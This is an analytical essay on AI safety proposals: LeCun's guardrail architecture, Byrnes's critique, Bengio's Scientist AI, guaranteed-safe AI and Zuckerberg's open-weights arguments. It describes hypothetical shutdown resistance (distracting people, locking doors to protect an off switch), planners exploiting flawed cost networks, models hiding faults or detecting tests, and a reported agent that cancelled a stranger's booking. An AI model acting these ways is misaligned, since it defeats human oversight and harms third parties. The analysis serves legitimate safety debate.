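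Finally, the designers have to count a shutdown as a failure. They could instead give it the same score as a finished job, and then the robot would gain nothing by interfering. But the scores would have to match almost exactly. If a shutdown scored slightly better than finishing the job, the robot would have a reason to get itself switched off.

LeCun's reply about the delivered coffee is correct once the job is done. *L* is then zero and the motive is gone, which is a good argument for giving machines short tasks with a clear end. But people are most likely to need the switch while the job is unfinished and going wrong. The machine in his 2022 paper also has to keep its intrinsic cost low over the long run, a task that never ends.

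He also argued that subgoals are much weaker drives than hardwired objectives, since otherwise orangutans would try to dominate one another. That may be true of animals, but an AI planner adds up expected losses, and a loss of 10 counts the same whether it comes from a hardwired drive or a chain of reasoning.

A better defence would be a broader guardrail that penalises any plan that makes people less able to stop the robot. This would cover both the distraction and the locked door. To apply it, the machine would have to predict how each plan affects a person's attention, beliefs and options. It would also have to tell improper influence from the ordinary kind, because a robot that does its job well also makes people less likely to switch it off. Nobody could define improper influence as a simple formula over sensor readings, so the designers would probably have to train a network to recognise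 it.

Russell wanted to give up fixed objectives. A machine that is uncertain what people want should avoid disturbing parts of the world whose value is unclear to it, and it can treat a person reaching for its off switch as evidence that its plan is wrong. LeCun's design does not include this uncertainty about the machine's built-in objective, which he calls its intrinsic cost.

People still disagree about whether the danger arises only if a designer is careless. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton believes that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise it needs to survive. The test he had cited as a sign that chatbots "want to survive like we do" is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, said that nothing else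 mattered, and explained how it might copy itself to another server. LeCun could fairly call that a moronic objective, but the robot in the example above has an ordinary job and a guardrail.

### Byrnes on the machine's drives

Byrnes applied the argument to LeCun's design in May 2023, in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He starts with hunger, pain and curiosity, three drives that LeCun suggests for the intrinsic cost. A robot that dislikes a low battery and foresees that people might not recharge it has a reason to sweet-talk them, or to get into a position where it can recharge without permission. If it dislikes pain, it has a reason to gain power over anyone who might hurt it or fail to protect it, and if it is curious, to escape from people who might not give it anything interesting to do.

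Designers could leave these drives out, but Byrnes doubts this would help much. A machine may need curiosity to learn at all, and a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell creates the same motives.

Byrnes anticipates the objection that humans have all three drives too, and many of them are good colleagues. He answers that most people also have innate drives towards kindness and following norms. Sociopaths get hungry and curious like everyone else, and treating them well does not make them kind. Hunger and curiosity are tolerable in most people because these other drives hold them in check, and LeCun's machine would need an equivalent.

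LeCun names social drives of this kind in his paper but doesn't explain how to build them, so Byrnes imagines a method. Engineers record video from a robot's cameras and pay people to rate the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether nearby humans are joyful, whether the robot is in human company, whether somebody is praising it, and whether somebody is in pain. The engineers combine the ratings into a single prosociality score, with pain counting against it, and train a network to predict the score for any frame. Then they freeze the network and put it into the intrinsic cost.

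Suppose the robot straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin drips, and they deliriously thank it for not turning the drugs off. The robot has company, interaction, joy and praise, and nobody is in pain, so the network might well give this scene a perfect score. Byrnes says he sees no strong reason to expect that the robot wouldn't do something like this, though he doesn't claim it would do exactly this.

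Better questions might rule out the heroin, but they would not solve two problems with generalising to unfamiliar situations. The score network learned from scenes that people had labelled, and it could be badly wrong when it has to score a scene unlike any of them. The critic, which estimates future costs, learned from what the robot has experienced, so its estimates could also be badly wrong for the untried kinds of plans it has to evaluate.

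Most trained networks have this weakness, and people use them anyway because strange inputs are rare. But the planner in LeCun's machine seeks them out. Suppose that one harmful plan in a million gets an excellent score by mistake. A machine that picked plans at random would almost never choose it, but a planner that compares millions of plans and takes the one with the best score probably will. This is why Byrnes calls the problems adversarial, with the AI itself as the adversary. In his example, a robot that enjoys films of happy people starts editing its own films and finds that certain odd textures score far higher than any real person. That seems harmless, but it could become dangerous if somebody tries to turn the film off.

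The flaw is related to model exploitation, in which the world model predicts the wrong future. But Byrnes's robot can predict the future perfectly and still choose badly, because the network that evaluates predicted futures is wrong. Better world models, the main aim of LeCun's research, would not correct that network.

An obvious defence is to make the machine avoid unfamiliar plans. Byrnes thinks the idea has some merit, but warns that the simplest versions would cripple the machine's ability to learn new things or do research. That would be acceptable in a kitchen robot, but it would defeat the purpose of the superhuman research assistants LeCun hopes for.

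One commenter pointed out that in LeCun's design the intrinsic cost receives the machine's abstract description of the world, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might help the score network generalise, but thought it could make labelling much harder. For example, a person can be physically comfortable but deeply unhappy, and the right label would depend on whether the machine's description was about the comfort or the unhappiness.

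### How well the replies work

LeCun seems never to have answered Byrnes directly, although Byrnes's post ends by asking him whether he thinks the problem is worth working on. Others have defended the design. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* proposes an extra module, an "altruism controller", meant to steer the machine towards more pro-social plans after it has produced a bad one. The post concedes that the controller could also fail, and that if the machine can tamper with itself, even the "immutable" intrinsic cost is not safe. The controller is a reasonable improvement, but it needs a standard for what counts as a pro-social plan, and the engineers lacked that standard to begin with.

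The simplest reply to Byrnes is that he is criticising a vision paper. LeCun left every part of the machine unfinished, not just the intrinsic cost. Byrnes answers that if biologists published a plan for creating a new intelligent species, with only a few sentences on how to make it care about people, nobody would accept that the details could wait. He thinks the rest of the research should stop until somebody has solved the problem of the intrinsic cost.

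A reader can reject that last demand and still think he is right about the paper. Although a research proposal can reasonably include an unfinished cost module, LeCun has told the public that such machines will be safe and steerable, and that promise depends on the module.

LeCun's main reply is that engineers will refine guardrails step by step, as they did jet engines. This assumes that progress is gradual. In an online argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI takeover, LeCun called a "hard takeoff", a very sudden leap to superhuman ability, "utterly impossible". *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* objects that this is too strong, and puts the chance of a takeoff lasting only months at more than 10%.

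Even slow progress helps only if people notice the failures, survive them and can fix them. These conditions will probably hold for household robots, so LeCun's confidence seems justified there. It is less clear that they would hold for a more capable planner, because a system that can predict that people will repair it has a reason to hide its faults.

Repairs would also conflict with LeCun's rule that the intrinsic cost must not change. In 2019 he expected engineers to change it, saying that machines would be much easier to control than people because "we will be able to directly modify their intrinsic objective function". A commenter on Byrnes's post sensibly suggests reconciling the two positions by keeping the cost fixed within each version of the machine and having engineers change it slowly and carefully between versions. The machine would then have to accept being replaced, which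 raises the same problem as getting it to accept being switched off.

### The part that sets the weights

*Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence*, a post from July 2022, also argues that the configurator is critical for safety because adjusting it is the only way for people to change the machine's goals. But LeCun leaves this module largely unspecified, and the post describes it as a pointer to "all the component interactions LeCun doesn't want to think about".

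The gap matters because the configurator has to be trained. If its training rewards it for finishing tasks with a low total penalty, it will tend to reduce the weight of whatever gets in the way, including guardrails. In the off-switch example, cutting the guardrail's weight to below 0.9% of its original value would give disabling the switch a lower total penalty than leaving it alone.

Locking the guardrail weights would prevent this. But according to the post, if engineers train all the modules together, the configurator or the world model might still learn hidden policies of its own, and the labels on the diagram would then no longer describe what each part does.

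In the comments, one reader argued that a machine whose cost function keeps changing has no single consistent goal. Another answered that at any given moment it still picks the plan with the best expected result. The second reader is right about the off-switch example, which needs only one planning cycle. A machine whose priorities change every hour might have more trouble carrying out long schemes, but nobody would build it that way to make it safer.

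*Safety Implications* also contains the best argument for LeCun's approach. Because the machine plans explicitly, people who can read its world model can see what it is going to try and block a plan that includes a catastrophe. This is an advantage over a system whose reasons are spread through billions of weights. The post acknowledges that a powerful enough agent could learn to anticipate the checks. It also estimates that each extra nine of reliability, say from 99% to 99.9%, would take about ten times the resources.

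### Bengio's predictor without goals

LeCun's last line of defence in 2019 was a specialised machine that polices the others. Chess programs show that a specialist can beat a generalist when the rules are fixed, but a rogue machine can choose its methods. It might use persuasion one day and hacking the next, so the police machine would have to understand nearly as much as its target. The police machine would also need its own objectives, which would have the same problems. LeCun answered that it would have jurisdiction only over AI systems, not people, but a machine with a badly specified objective could exceed that limit.

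A machine that only judges proposed actions has an easier job, and it may not need any goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose such a system, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part generates theories that explain the available data, and another uses those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. When an AI agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates how likely the action is to cause various harms and blocks it if the risk is too high.

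A year later, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues worked out the mathematics in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). Their training data distinguishes "somebody claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. The training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Like a weather model, it is meant to have no preference about the outcomes it predicts.

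The guardrail compares the risk of acting with the risk of doing nothing, and blocks an action if

log-odds(harm if it acts) − log-odds(harm if it abstains) > α

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If harm has a 1% chance when the system acts and a 0.1% chance when it abstains, acting makes the odds of harm about ten times higher, and the difference in log-odds is about 2.3. People choose the threshold α, and if they set it at 1, the guardrail would block the action.

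The operators of the robot with the off switch could ask the predictor how likely a plan is to leave people less able to stop the robot. The planner loses 10 if it leaves the switch alone, but the predictor loses nothing either way, so it has no incentive to rate the distraction as harmless.

That separation is the most important thing Bengio adds to LeCun's sketch. He also replaces the cost formula with a question in ordinary language. Even without a formula for empathy, a system that has learned from human writing might give a good estimate of whether an action would hurt somebody. People still have to decide which harms to ask about. The 2025 paper acknowledges that it seems impossible to formally define right and wrong behaviour without listing every case.

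A predictor could still develop hidden goals by accident, and the 2026 paper proves a limit on how likely that is:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by their training scores. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

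Those numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured either quantity for a real system. Bengio and colleagues argue, plausibly, that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and that *C* is small because nothing in training rewards such coordination. The theorem expresses a vague worry about hidden goals as two quantities that researchers can try to estimate, and LeCun has not offered anything comparable for his guardrails.

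The proof doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or larger agents that use the predictor as a component, as LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges. LawZero is the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build the system. The paper also sets aside queries designed to fool the predictor. That gap is close to Byrnes's objection, because an agent that learns which plans get through the guardrail can search for the predictor's errors. The 2025 paper suggests detecting and rejecting queries that could exploit such a loophole, but a good search might find loopholes that the detector misses.

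Bengio now wants to build an agent out of the predictor. He told Wiblin that one could ask the predictor how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and act on the answers. This looks a lot like LeCun's machine, which also predicts the results of its actions and weighs a task against guardrails. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that asking such a system for plans could bring back the risks of instrumental goals. Bengio believes similar mathematics can show that the agent is safe, but the published proof covers only the predictor.

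### Proof instead of a score

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states what must not happen, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee can be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

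LeCun's sketch includes the world model and, in its guardrails, a rough version of the specification, but it lacks a verifier. His planner scores the plans it considers and picks the best one, which gives little assurance about situations it hasn't encountered. A verifier would have to show that, in any situation the model allows, no behaviour the system might choose breaks the specification more often than the stated limit.

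The proposal is also stricter about the world model. The model should include all the effects that matter for the specification, though it doesn't have to describe everything else, and it should err on the side of caution where possible. For a robot carrying a knife, engineers might assume that a nearby hand could move anywhere within half a metre in the next second. If the robot's path is safe under that assumption, it is safe wherever the hand goes within that range. But the robot will often stop or take a longer route when it doesn't need to.

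Formal verification works best when the danger is physical and easy to define. Engineers can state a minimum distance between a blade and a hand, and they know roughly how fast hands move. For the off switch, they would have to define what it means for a person to remain able to stop the robot, and model how people respond to distraction. If the model didn't include that a ringing telephone draws people away from the switch, the verifier could produce a valid proof for a robot that makes the telephone ring.

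A system can reduce this danger by not relying on a single model of the world. A 2025 paper listed on Mila's page for the researcher Pietro Greiner considers how a system could calculate, before each action, a limit on the probability of breaking a safety specification when several theories of the world fit the evidence. If one credible theory includes people who answer telephones, the system should take it seriously even if the theory it rates most likely leaves them out. The paper ends with problems that researchers would have to solve before this could become a practical guardrail.

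## The argument that open weights make AI safer, and its critics

Zuckerberg expects AI safety to come from the people outside a company who can use its models. His explanation of how they would provide it changed between 2024 and 2026.

### The letter of July 2024

Zuckerberg published his letter, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", alongside Meta's Llama 3.1 models. He argued that open models are less likely to cause unintentional harm because many people can inspect them. The newsletter Transformer took unintentional harm to include loss of control. On misuse, Zuckerberg argued that large actors can hold off smaller ones.

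In a passage quoted in Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay in Favor of Open Source AI*, Zuckerberg also wrote that models learn from information already on the internet, so the first question about misuse should be whether a model makes more harm possible than a search engine does. That test was sensible for models that mostly repeated their training data, but it is less reassuring for a model that can find a new software flaw, because a search engine could not have returned that answer.

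Zuckerberg's argument about large actors depends on everyone having "similar generations of models". If they do, whoever has more computing power, usually a government or a large company, has more AI at work. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Time that large actors are not all benevolent and that authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to keep themselves in power. He added that AI-powered cyberattacks and disinformation are a much greater danger to countries with young institutions and little money. A government with few data centres may have no more computing power than a well-funded gang, so the check Zuckerberg describes would be weakest there.

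Andrea Miotti, who runs the AI safety group Control AI, objected that defenders have to get lucky every time because attackers need to get lucky only once. Defenders who stop each attack 99% of the time stop 100 in a row only about 37% of the time, by the same arithmetic as in LeCun's formula for language models. This is tolerable for most crime, because a bank that loses money in one attack can improve its defences before the next. But Miotti was thinking of viruses, which can spread in days while a treatment takes years, and it isn't obvious that extra computing power would speed up treatments enough.

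Zuckerberg argued against keeping models closed because most technology companies couldn't stop China from stealing their weights. He said closed models would therefore end up with a few big companies and America's adversaries, while universities and small firms went without. Miotti answered that Zuckerberg's solution was "to just give it to them for free". The threat of theft does weaken the case for secrecy, but only against thieves with the resources of a state, because criminals who could never break into a laboratory can still download Llama.

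Even then, Zuckerberg did not promise to release everything. He said on a podcast in 2024 that open release might stop being safe if AI's capabilities changed significantly (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*).

### The many-eyes argument, premise by premise

The many-eyes argument comes from software, where the programmer Eric Raymond put it as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". To apply it to AI models, one has to accept five premises:

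1. Outsiders who have the weights can see flaws that the developer missed.
2. Enough of them look, and they look for the right flaws.
3. They can repair what they find.
4. The repair reaches the copies that people are running.
5. The same access doesn't help attackers more than it helps defenders.

Software and models differ most on the first premise. In 2014 researchers found a flaw, known as Heartbleed, in OpenSSL, a free program that much of the web used for encryption. The code didn't check the length of an incoming message, so an attacker could make a server send back parts of its memory. The flaw had been in public code for two years, but once somebody noticed it, programmers could find the exact place and fix it with a few lines.

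Nobody can read a model's weights like that. A tendency to fool an automatic scorer, for example, would be spread over many numbers that mean nothing individually.

Defenders of open weights can answer that people don't need to read the weights, because they can run the model. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by many technology companies including Meta, says that outsiders can examine how open models behave, find their vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. Anyone with the weights can test a model as often as they can afford to, and the company that released it can't watch them or shut them out. They can also study the network's internal activity while it runs, which a customer of a closed model usually can't do.

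This is a good answer, and it makes open weights valuable for research. But it replaces reading with testing, and testing only finds flaws that show up in the tests. Suppose each tester has a small chance *q* of triggering a particular flaw, and *n* people test independently. The chance that at least one of them finds it is

P(found) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If *q* is one in a thousand, 1,000 testers have a 63% chance of finding the flaw and 5,000 have a 99% chance, so adding testers helps greatly with ordinary faults. But suppose a model has learned to misbehave only in a rare situation, and each tester has a one-in-a-billion chance of creating it. A million testers would have only a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw. A model that can detect testing could lower *q* further, and adding testers using the same methods would not raise it.

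The third premise is also weaker for models. The usual repair is fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour without showing what it has learned instead. If someone noticed that the coin-collecting agent described earlier was going to the wrong place, they could retrain it with coins in many places. They would then have to test it again, because it might have learned some other rule that fits all of those places.

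The companies behind the letter concede most of the difficulty with the fourth premise. They write that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight AI, adds that people can bypass a model's safeguards.

Nobody could force server owners to install the software repair for Heartbleed either, but most did because they wanted to be safe, and the same motive would operate with AI. A hospital that learned its model had a hidden goal would want to replace it, whereas a criminal who had stripped out the safeguards would keep the old copy. Being unable to recall weights is therefore a bigger problem for misuse than for loss of control, though critics often don't make that distinction. Still, the hospital may be running a version that another firm fine-tuned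 for medical work. Somebody would have to rebuild that version from the corrected model, and the hospital might not know which model it came from.

The strongest published challenge to the fifth premise came three days after the letter, from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In a statement on Anthropic's website, he agreed with much of the letter but not with its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was "at least as likely". In biology, for example, he said a capable model might help somebody quickly weaponise a virus with easily obtained materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He wanted developers to settle such questions by testing models before release. That seems right, because the balance between attack and defence may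 well differ between fields, and neither side can infer it from the history of software.

The signatories make a stronger case when they criticise closed models. They write that these models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that attackers can breach the companies that hold them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, and no outsider could examine them before the attack. A company can get some outside scrutiny by letting researchers study its unpublished weights, but it chooses those researchers.

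The many-eyes argument works reasonably well for faults that testers can trigger and users want to fix. Loss of control involves a goal that may not show in the model's behavior until it matters, which makes it harder to test for.

### Second thoughts in 2025

A year after the letter, Zuckerberg announced a new aim in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, dated 30 July 2025. He wanted everyone to have a superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, that helps them reach their own goals. He wrote that Meta's AI systems had begun to improve themselves, slowly but undeniably. He also wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

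Investors asked Zuckerberg about this on the same day's earnings call, which Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes. He said his thinking had not particularly changed, since Meta had never released everything. He gave two commercial reasons for holding models back: some were getting too big for most other people to run, and releasing those might mainly help competitors. He also said "real superintelligence" would raise different safety concerns.

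The commercial reasons are a clear change from his earlier position. In 2024 he wrote that releasing any one model did not give away a massive advantage, because intense competition always kept the next best models close behind. Nolan notes that he also said releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue, because the company did not depend on selling access to models.

The safety reason is harder to reconcile with the letter. If outside scrutiny makes a model safe, a more dangerous model needs more of it, and Meta should be most eager to publish the weights of its strongest system. Zuckerberg's caution makes sense if he thought wrongdoers would gain more from such a model than inspectors would, but then the 2024 argument holds only up to some level of ability. He didn't say what that level was, or which new concerns he had in mind.

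Some readers doubted that Zuckerberg meant superintelligence at all. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concluded that the letter made sense if the word stood for "cool tricks with smart glasses" and better feeds. AGI Friday's *Zuckerberg's Meta Confusion* repeated this verdict. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, took the plan more seriously but also criticized it. Zuckerberg had contrasted his vision with that of companies that want to automate all valuable work. According to Futurism, Adler replied that business owners who receive a personal superintelligence will use it to automate other people's work if they can, whatever Meta intends. Adler was talking about jobs, but his point also applies to safety, because a company that hands out a general tool gives up most of its control over how people use it.

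### The balance-of-power argument

Zuckerberg made a new argument in the summer of 2026, first briefly in the Wall Street Journal in late July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), and then in full on 10 August in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. PPC Land (2026) counted the phrase "balance of power" 23 times in the full version's 6,542 words. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said he was "more worried about centralization than I am about any of the specific risks" that others discuss.

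Zuckerberg still makes the many-eyes argument in the essay, but he applies it to cybersecurity. He doesn't mention inspecting weights when he discusses existential risk.

He first argues that because people want different things, a single superintelligence would have to put some people's values above others' and could not be benevolent to everyone. He therefore calls the attempt to perfect one such machine "fundamentally flawed". In his view, many people and businesses should have agents aligned to their own goals, and these agents will check one another as rivals do in a market. He adds that it would also help if several leading laboratories built models with different values.

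Disagreement about values is a good reason to spread out the power to direct AI instead of letting one company choose values for the whole world. It has less to do with loss of control, because it doesn't show that people can direct AI. People who disagree bitterly about taxes or religion can all want a machine to stop when somebody presses the switch, and a machine that keeps running is a problem for all of them.

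Zuckerberg illustrates the argument with the example of a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, they could win a bad case in court. If everybody had one, he writes, justice would be fairer than it is now, when the richer side can often pay for more skill. Similarly, if only one person had a superintelligent hacker, they could break into almost anything, but if everybody had one, people would use them to find and fix security holes first.

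The lawyer example works because a court has a judge. The two sides compete under rules that neither wrote, and a state stronger than both enforces the result. It is less obvious who the judge would be among superintelligent agents. Zuckerberg proposes that laboratories give the government partly trained versions of new models so that officials can secure critical systems before the models are released. That would help against hackers, but it would not make the government a judge that the agents have to obey.

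In cybersecurity, anyone who finds a vulnerability can exploit it or fix it. If defenders repair their systems faster than attackers break in, wide access could well leave everyone safer in the long run. The period before then is dangerous, and Zuckerberg recognises this when he asks leading AI companies to commit engineers to hardening critical systems in the near term. He doesn't offer a matching example for biology, in which everyone has a superintelligent virologist. There he calls for humility, tighter control of physical materials and faster approval of treatments, and writes that "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge" Meta's strategy should change.

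The journalist Casey Newton criticized this weakness in his Platformer column *Superintelligence is a dragon*, which discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. He wrote that Zuckerberg never explains how his approach would handle "a harm we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic. The title comes from a television drama in which one family with dragons enforces a brutal peace, but two sides with dragons fight a ruinous war. The drama isn't evidence about AI, but it illustrates that a balance of power sometimes deters war and sometimes leads to it.

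Zuckerberg's argument also has two aims that are in tension. He wants the balance of power to favour individuals over institutions for the sake of freedom, but he also wants the defenders, chiefly the police and the military, always to have more power and resources than bad actors, to prevent misuse. Both are possible if the state is stronger than any one person but weaker than the public as a whole, which is roughly how democracies work now. He does not show that this would remain true when a few people with enough computing power could do the work of thousands.

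In both of Zuckerberg's examples, the AI does what its user wants, and the danger comes from another person. To guard against loss of control, the agents would have to check each other even when some of them no longer serve anyone. If they all run on the same model, they share any hidden flaw in it. Models from different laboratories would be less likely to share a flaw, so Zuckerberg's suggestion of several laboratories is probably the most useful part of the argument. Even then, because of instrumental convergence, the agents might compete for money and computing power but all prefer a world in which people could not switch them off.

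Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, addressed this gap most directly. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Aguirre pointed to recent cases of AI models hacking other companies, including one that involved a Meta model. He asked what made Meta think that it, or anyone, could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". He wants governments to pause the development of advanced AI. Someone who rejects a pause can still think his question needs an answer, because a balance of power that favours people depends on the agents on their side obeying them.

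### Agents that serve their users

Zuckerberg answers that the agents will obey because nobody would use them otherwise. In Meta's August essay, he writes that most laboratories treat alignment as a way to enforce one central set of values. He cites a leading model that refused to help with a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical. Meta would instead make sure an agent shares its user's goals and values, within "important legal and safety boundaries".

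The refusal in his example sounds absurd, and companies that impose their opinions on customers deserve the criticism. But an agent can also go too far in serving its user. In his newsletter from that week, *AI #181*, Mowshowitz discusses a man in Australia who asked an agent to get him into a popular gym class and then to move him up the waiting list. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, so it cancelled the place of the person at the top of the list. It couldn't undo the cancellation when the man asked it to.

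Some people called that agent aligned to its user. Mowshowitz, who was not discussing Zuckerberg in this passage, strongly disagreed. He wrote that if he asked for a paperclip and the agent murdered his neighbour to get one, he would have his paperclip but would be horrified. Zuckerberg could accept this, since he wants agents to share a person's values as well as carry out instructions. A user who is delighted to have jumped the queue is a harder case. The other gym-goers then have only their own agents and the legal and safety boundaries to protect them. Their agents might take the place back. The boundaries are a central set of rules that the company chooses, so Zuckerberg needs some of the kind of alignment he criticises.

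He then argues that people will not trust agents that act against their interests, so if billions of people are using and scrutinising personal agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". He thinks this should be enough to create the checks and balances that keep everyone safe.

Wide adoption is some evidence that an agent is sound, because people would soon drop one that lost their money or insulted their friends, and competing companies would learn from the failure. But it is weak evidence against flaws that users can't see. Suppose a sound agent has a 90% chance of winning billions of users, and an agent that behaves well now but would resist correction later has an 85% chance. Mass adoption would then raise the odds that the agent is the sound one rather than the flawed one by a factor of 0.90 / 0.85, or about 1.06. This evidence would also arrive only after billions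 of people depended on the agent, when a flaw would do the most harm.

Facebook is a counterexample because it shows that people can freely choose a product, use it every day and still be wrong about what it does to them. Billions of people used it while its software optimized for measures of success that the company later gave up, as LeCun himself pointed out in the 2019 argument with Russell. Platformer makes a similar comparison with Meta's social networks, which people took for toys before the harms became clear.

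### A hundredfold gain on 1% of the world's compute

The essay is candid about the risk from AI systems that improve themselves. Zuckerberg writes that any laboratory that doesn't devote a lot of computing power to self-improvement will fall behind. He also writes that such a system might get 100 or more times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of power. It could then outweigh everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's compute, and become "the singular superintelligence we fear".

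LeCun calls an AI takeover science fiction, so the two men who made these remedies famous disagree about whether this danger is real.

Zuckerberg doesn't say how small the fraction could be, but his own figure gives the answer. Let *s* be the system's share of the world's compute and *g* the number of times more efficient it is than everything else. Its share of all effective computing power is

g × s / (g × s + 1 − s)

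With *g* = 100 and *s* = 1%, the system has 1 unit of effective power and everyone else combined has 0.99, so it would match the rest of the world using 1% of the world's compute.

His main answer is that Meta and like-minded companies should build so much computing capacity that they can use enough of it for self-improvement to stay competitive and still commit "the significant majority" to people's own goals. The table shows what that would achieve in two extreme cases.

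| Compute spent on self-improvement | Its share of effective power if it keeps the 100-fold gain | Its share if everybody gets the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 1% |
| 10% | 92% | 10% |
| 20% | 96% | 20% |
| 40% | 99% | 40% |

Reserving 80% of the world's compute for people leaves them with 80% of the effective power, as Zuckerberg intends, if everybody gets the gain from self-improvement. Their share falls to 4% if only the self-improving system gets it. His answer therefore depends almost entirely on sharing the gain, which he doesn't mention in that passage.

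There is a decent case that sharing would happen. A company pays for self-improvement research because it wants better products, so it would have good reason to put a more efficient method into the agents it sells. Elsewhere in the essay, Zuckerberg writes that innovations in AI are "quickly copied and absorbed within months", and open weights would speed this up. A 100-fold gain would also probably come in many steps, and others could copy each one before the next arrives.

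Then the balance depends on how fast the system improves compared with how quickly the improvements spread. If its efficiency doubles every *d* months and everyone else is *m* months behind, its lead is

2^(m/d)

Suppose the delay is two months and the system runs on 20% of the world's compute. If its efficiency doubles every two months, its lead is 2, and people keep two thirds of the effective power. If it doubles every month, its lead is 4, and the two sides have equal power. If it doubles about every two weeks, its lead is 16, and people keep a fifth. Zuckerberg's remedy could work if efficiency doubles every two months but would fail if it doubles every two weeks, and nobody knows which is more realistic.

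In these figures, computing power stands in for power over the world, which overstates the danger somewhat. A very clever system without money, machinery or access to other people's computers can't do much, however efficient it is. The figures also rest on the assumption that the self-improving system shares its discoveries. A system with a hidden goal would have a reason to keep the best ones to itself or describe them badly, and the recipients might not notice.

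Zuckerberg's second answer is that several laboratories could reach self-improvement at around the same time. If two self-improving systems each ran on 1% of the world's compute with the 100-fold gain, each would have about a third of the effective power, and people would direct the remaining third. The systems could check one another, but together they would have more power than people. Zuckerberg accepts part of this, writing that nobody has a clear reason to expect such systems to be benevolent.

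He falls back on supervision. An AI that improves itself is "by definition directing and advancing its own goals", he writes, so laboratories should watch its objectives and whether they can control them, and coordinate if they see signs of harm. "By definition" is too strong, since engineers could give such a system the single task of making some code run faster. The advice to watch its objectives is sound, but it brings back the problem he had hoped to avoid. Before any balance of power can help, somebody has to find out what a very capable machine is aiming for and be able to correct it.

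### Who would hold the power

The balance-of-power argument doesn't strictly require open weights. Zuckerberg promises everyone a free or cheap agent, and people could have one without downloading a model. Meta would run most of these agents in its own data centres.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralised AI for decades, thinks this defeats the purpose. In a reply published the same day as the essay and quoted at length in Shimabukuro (2026), he agrees with the stated goal but points out that a balance of power among a system's users is different from a balance of power over the system. If every personal superintelligence runs on Meta's machines under Meta's licences, Meta still controls the power that people are given access to. Goertzel calls this "home ownership in a company town". He also complains that Zuckerberg says almost nothing about how anyone would build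 a superintelligent mind's values.

Goertzel's objection is especially damaging because it accepts the premise that concentration is dangerous. Zuckerberg promises a private mode in which even Meta could not see a user's information, but Meta could still change the model or switch the service off. Open weights would give people more protection, because anyone who has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever Meta decides. The balance-of-power argument therefore supports open weights more strongly than it supports the hosted agents that most people would use.

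Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, takes a similar position. He told Chan and Ortutay that Zuckerberg was "annoyingly out of touch on his best day" but right about the importance of open-source AI, which people will need to protect things like voting systems from AI-assisted hackers. But Lane wants as much competition as possible, and he said that if everyone used systems Meta had designed, only Meta would benefit, even if those systems were fully open.

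Other critics focused on Meta's motives. Platformer listed policies in the essay that would help Meta's business, including faster data centre construction, fewer restrictions on training data and legal protection for training one model on another's outputs. Mowshowitz read the summer's open releases largely as an admission that Meta's new models were not among the best. A company that is behind loses less by giving its models away, and Zuckerberg's 2025 remark about helping competitors fits that reading.

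LeCun has long made the opposite accusation. In October 2023 he wrote on X that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were lobbying to capture AI regulation, and that researchers who warned of catastrophe, including Hinton and Bengio, were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open AI research. Two years later, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model Claude for espionage, he told a worried US senator that people who wanted to regulate open models out of existence were manipulating him.

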